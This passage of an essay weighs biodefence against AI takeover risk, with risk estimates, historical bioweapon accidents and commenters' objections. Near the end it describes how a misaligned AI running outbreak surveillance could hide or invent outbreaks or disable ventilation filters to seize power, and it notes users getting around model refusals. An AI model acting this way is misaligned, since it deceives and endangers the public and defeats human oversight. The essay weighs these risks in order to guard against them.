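Larsen's 8 percent leaves out biological attacks by people and by AIs that lag behind the leader. He guesses that people could add about 1 percentage point of existential risk, and lagging AIs about 2 during the chaos of rapid AI progress, though he isn't confident in either figure. By these estimates, perfect biodefence would avert about 11 points of existential risk in total. The objections about politics and successor alignment hardly affect the extra three points, which don't depend on what the most powerful AI would do if people blocked its biological route.

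Existential risk also leaves out disasters that kill many people but don't permanently ruin humanity's future. Most failed takeover attempts would probably be disasters of this kind. If there were a 10 percent chance of a failed biological attack that killed 200 million people, defences that prevented three-quarters of those deaths would save 15 million lives in expectation.

The defences would help with accidents too. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a Soviet test of a smallpox weapon at sea once exposed a fishing boat. Officials quarantined and vaccinated people when the boat returned, and contained the disease. Anthrax from a Soviet facility also drifted over the city of Sverdlovsk. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea still have biological weapons programmes.

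Snyder-Beattie also said that the Center for Global Development, a think tank, puts the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years at about 50 percent. The World Health Organization estimates that COVID-19 caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years. Defences that halved the deaths in a similar pandemic would therefore save nearly 4 million lives in expectation. That is much less than the 80 million lives that one percentage point of extinction risk represents, but accepting the estimate doesn't require believing that an AI takeover is possible.

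### Biological risk while AI improves

The benefits of stopping human attackers may grow over the next few years. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) responds to people who want to build superintelligence quickly so that it can protect humanity from engineered plagues. It argues that AI will increase this danger before reducing it, even if AI models refuse to help anyone make weapons. Some users will get around the refusals, and some companies will be less careful than others. But the main problem is that AI speeds up biology in general, and researchers can't advance the whole field without also producing the knowledge that attackers need.

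Suppose people would otherwise take a hundred years to learn how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. If AI did a century of research in ten years, people could know how by 2036. Governments would have much less time to respond to each new danger.

Several commenters objected. One said that the argument assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the systems for managing it. Another thought that people could steer AI towards monitoring and early warning, which might give them a lot more time. A third doubted that the danger was new, and guessed that some states had been able to make such a pathogen for decades but that none had wanted to end the world.

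The essay also says that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant, because the ability to cause extinction will rise from zero whatever that balance is. This conclusion seems hasty, because whether a pathogen could kill everyone depends partly on how many people have masks and clean air.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* also argues that biological risk is lowest if little time passes between AI that speeds up biology and superintelligence that controls everything, but that the risk of takeover is then highest because people have little time to solve alignment.

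If AI improves slowly, human attackers and lagging AIs have years to cause a pandemic, and defences could save many lives without preventing any takeover. If AI improves quickly, takeover makes up more of the danger, and people may have time to use only the defences they already have. Stockpiles built early would help in both cases.

These defences would also weaken one argument for rushing to build superintelligence. A society that could survive an engineered pandemic would have less need of a superintelligence to protect it, and could more safely slow down AI development. Biodefence might make a takeover less likely in this way even if no AI ever considered using a pathogen. The effect is probably small, though, because companies also race to make money and beat their competitors.

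### How relying on defences could backfire

Defences could make people careless. A government with masks for everyone might allow companies to release AIs that it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If the defences cut the chance of a takeover by two percentage points and the carelessness raised it by three, people would be worse off. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that a similar effect had cancelled out the benefit of safer cars, because Americans drove them more recklessly, but later research found that seat belts still save many lives. The comparison may be too reassuring, since reckless drivers also endanger themselves, while an AI company mostly endangers other people.

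Carelessness seems most likely if officials describe biodefence as protection against AI takeover in general. Even on Larsen's optimistic figures, perfect biodefence would remove only about one-ninth of the takeover risk.

Biodefence could also take money and people away from alignment. On the same figures, alignment work that cut the chance of a takeover by a ninth would avert as much existential risk as perfect biodefence would by blocking takeovers. Ajeya discusses how people should choose between AI and biosecurity in *Ajeya's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ajeya thinks most generalists in that community who work on AI are trying to prevent takeover and ordinary misuse, and that this work is directly comparable with biosecurity. One commenter saw little evidence that biology poses an existential risk at all, and another offered mirror bacteria as an example of such a risk.

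Generalists and donors have to choose between biosecurity and AI safety, but many specialists don't. An engineer who designs respirators probably wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research. Few people work full-time on the worst biological catastrophes, so even doubling their number would take hardly anyone away from AI safety. The competition would be more serious if governments spent tens of billions of dollars on masks and counted it as their AI safety budget.

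The most direct danger is putting AI in charge of the defences. An AI that analysed all the sewage samples could hide a real outbreak, or invent one to keep people at home while it seized power. An AI that controlled a city's ventilation could switch off the filters. People could reduce these dangers by having separate laboratories check some samples with simpler software, and by giving filter fans a manual switch.

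More ambitious kinds of biodefence would be harder to protect than masks and mechanical filters, which don't require anyone to trust an AI. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI could speed up biology without increasing the danger only if it controlled all of science and stopped people from using what they knew. If that AI were misaligned, people would have given it much of the power it needed for a takeover. One commenter suggested building AIs that can only monitor for biological threats, with other institutions to check them. That would be safer than giving one AI control of every laboratory, but people would still have to verify that the monitors couldn't do anything else.
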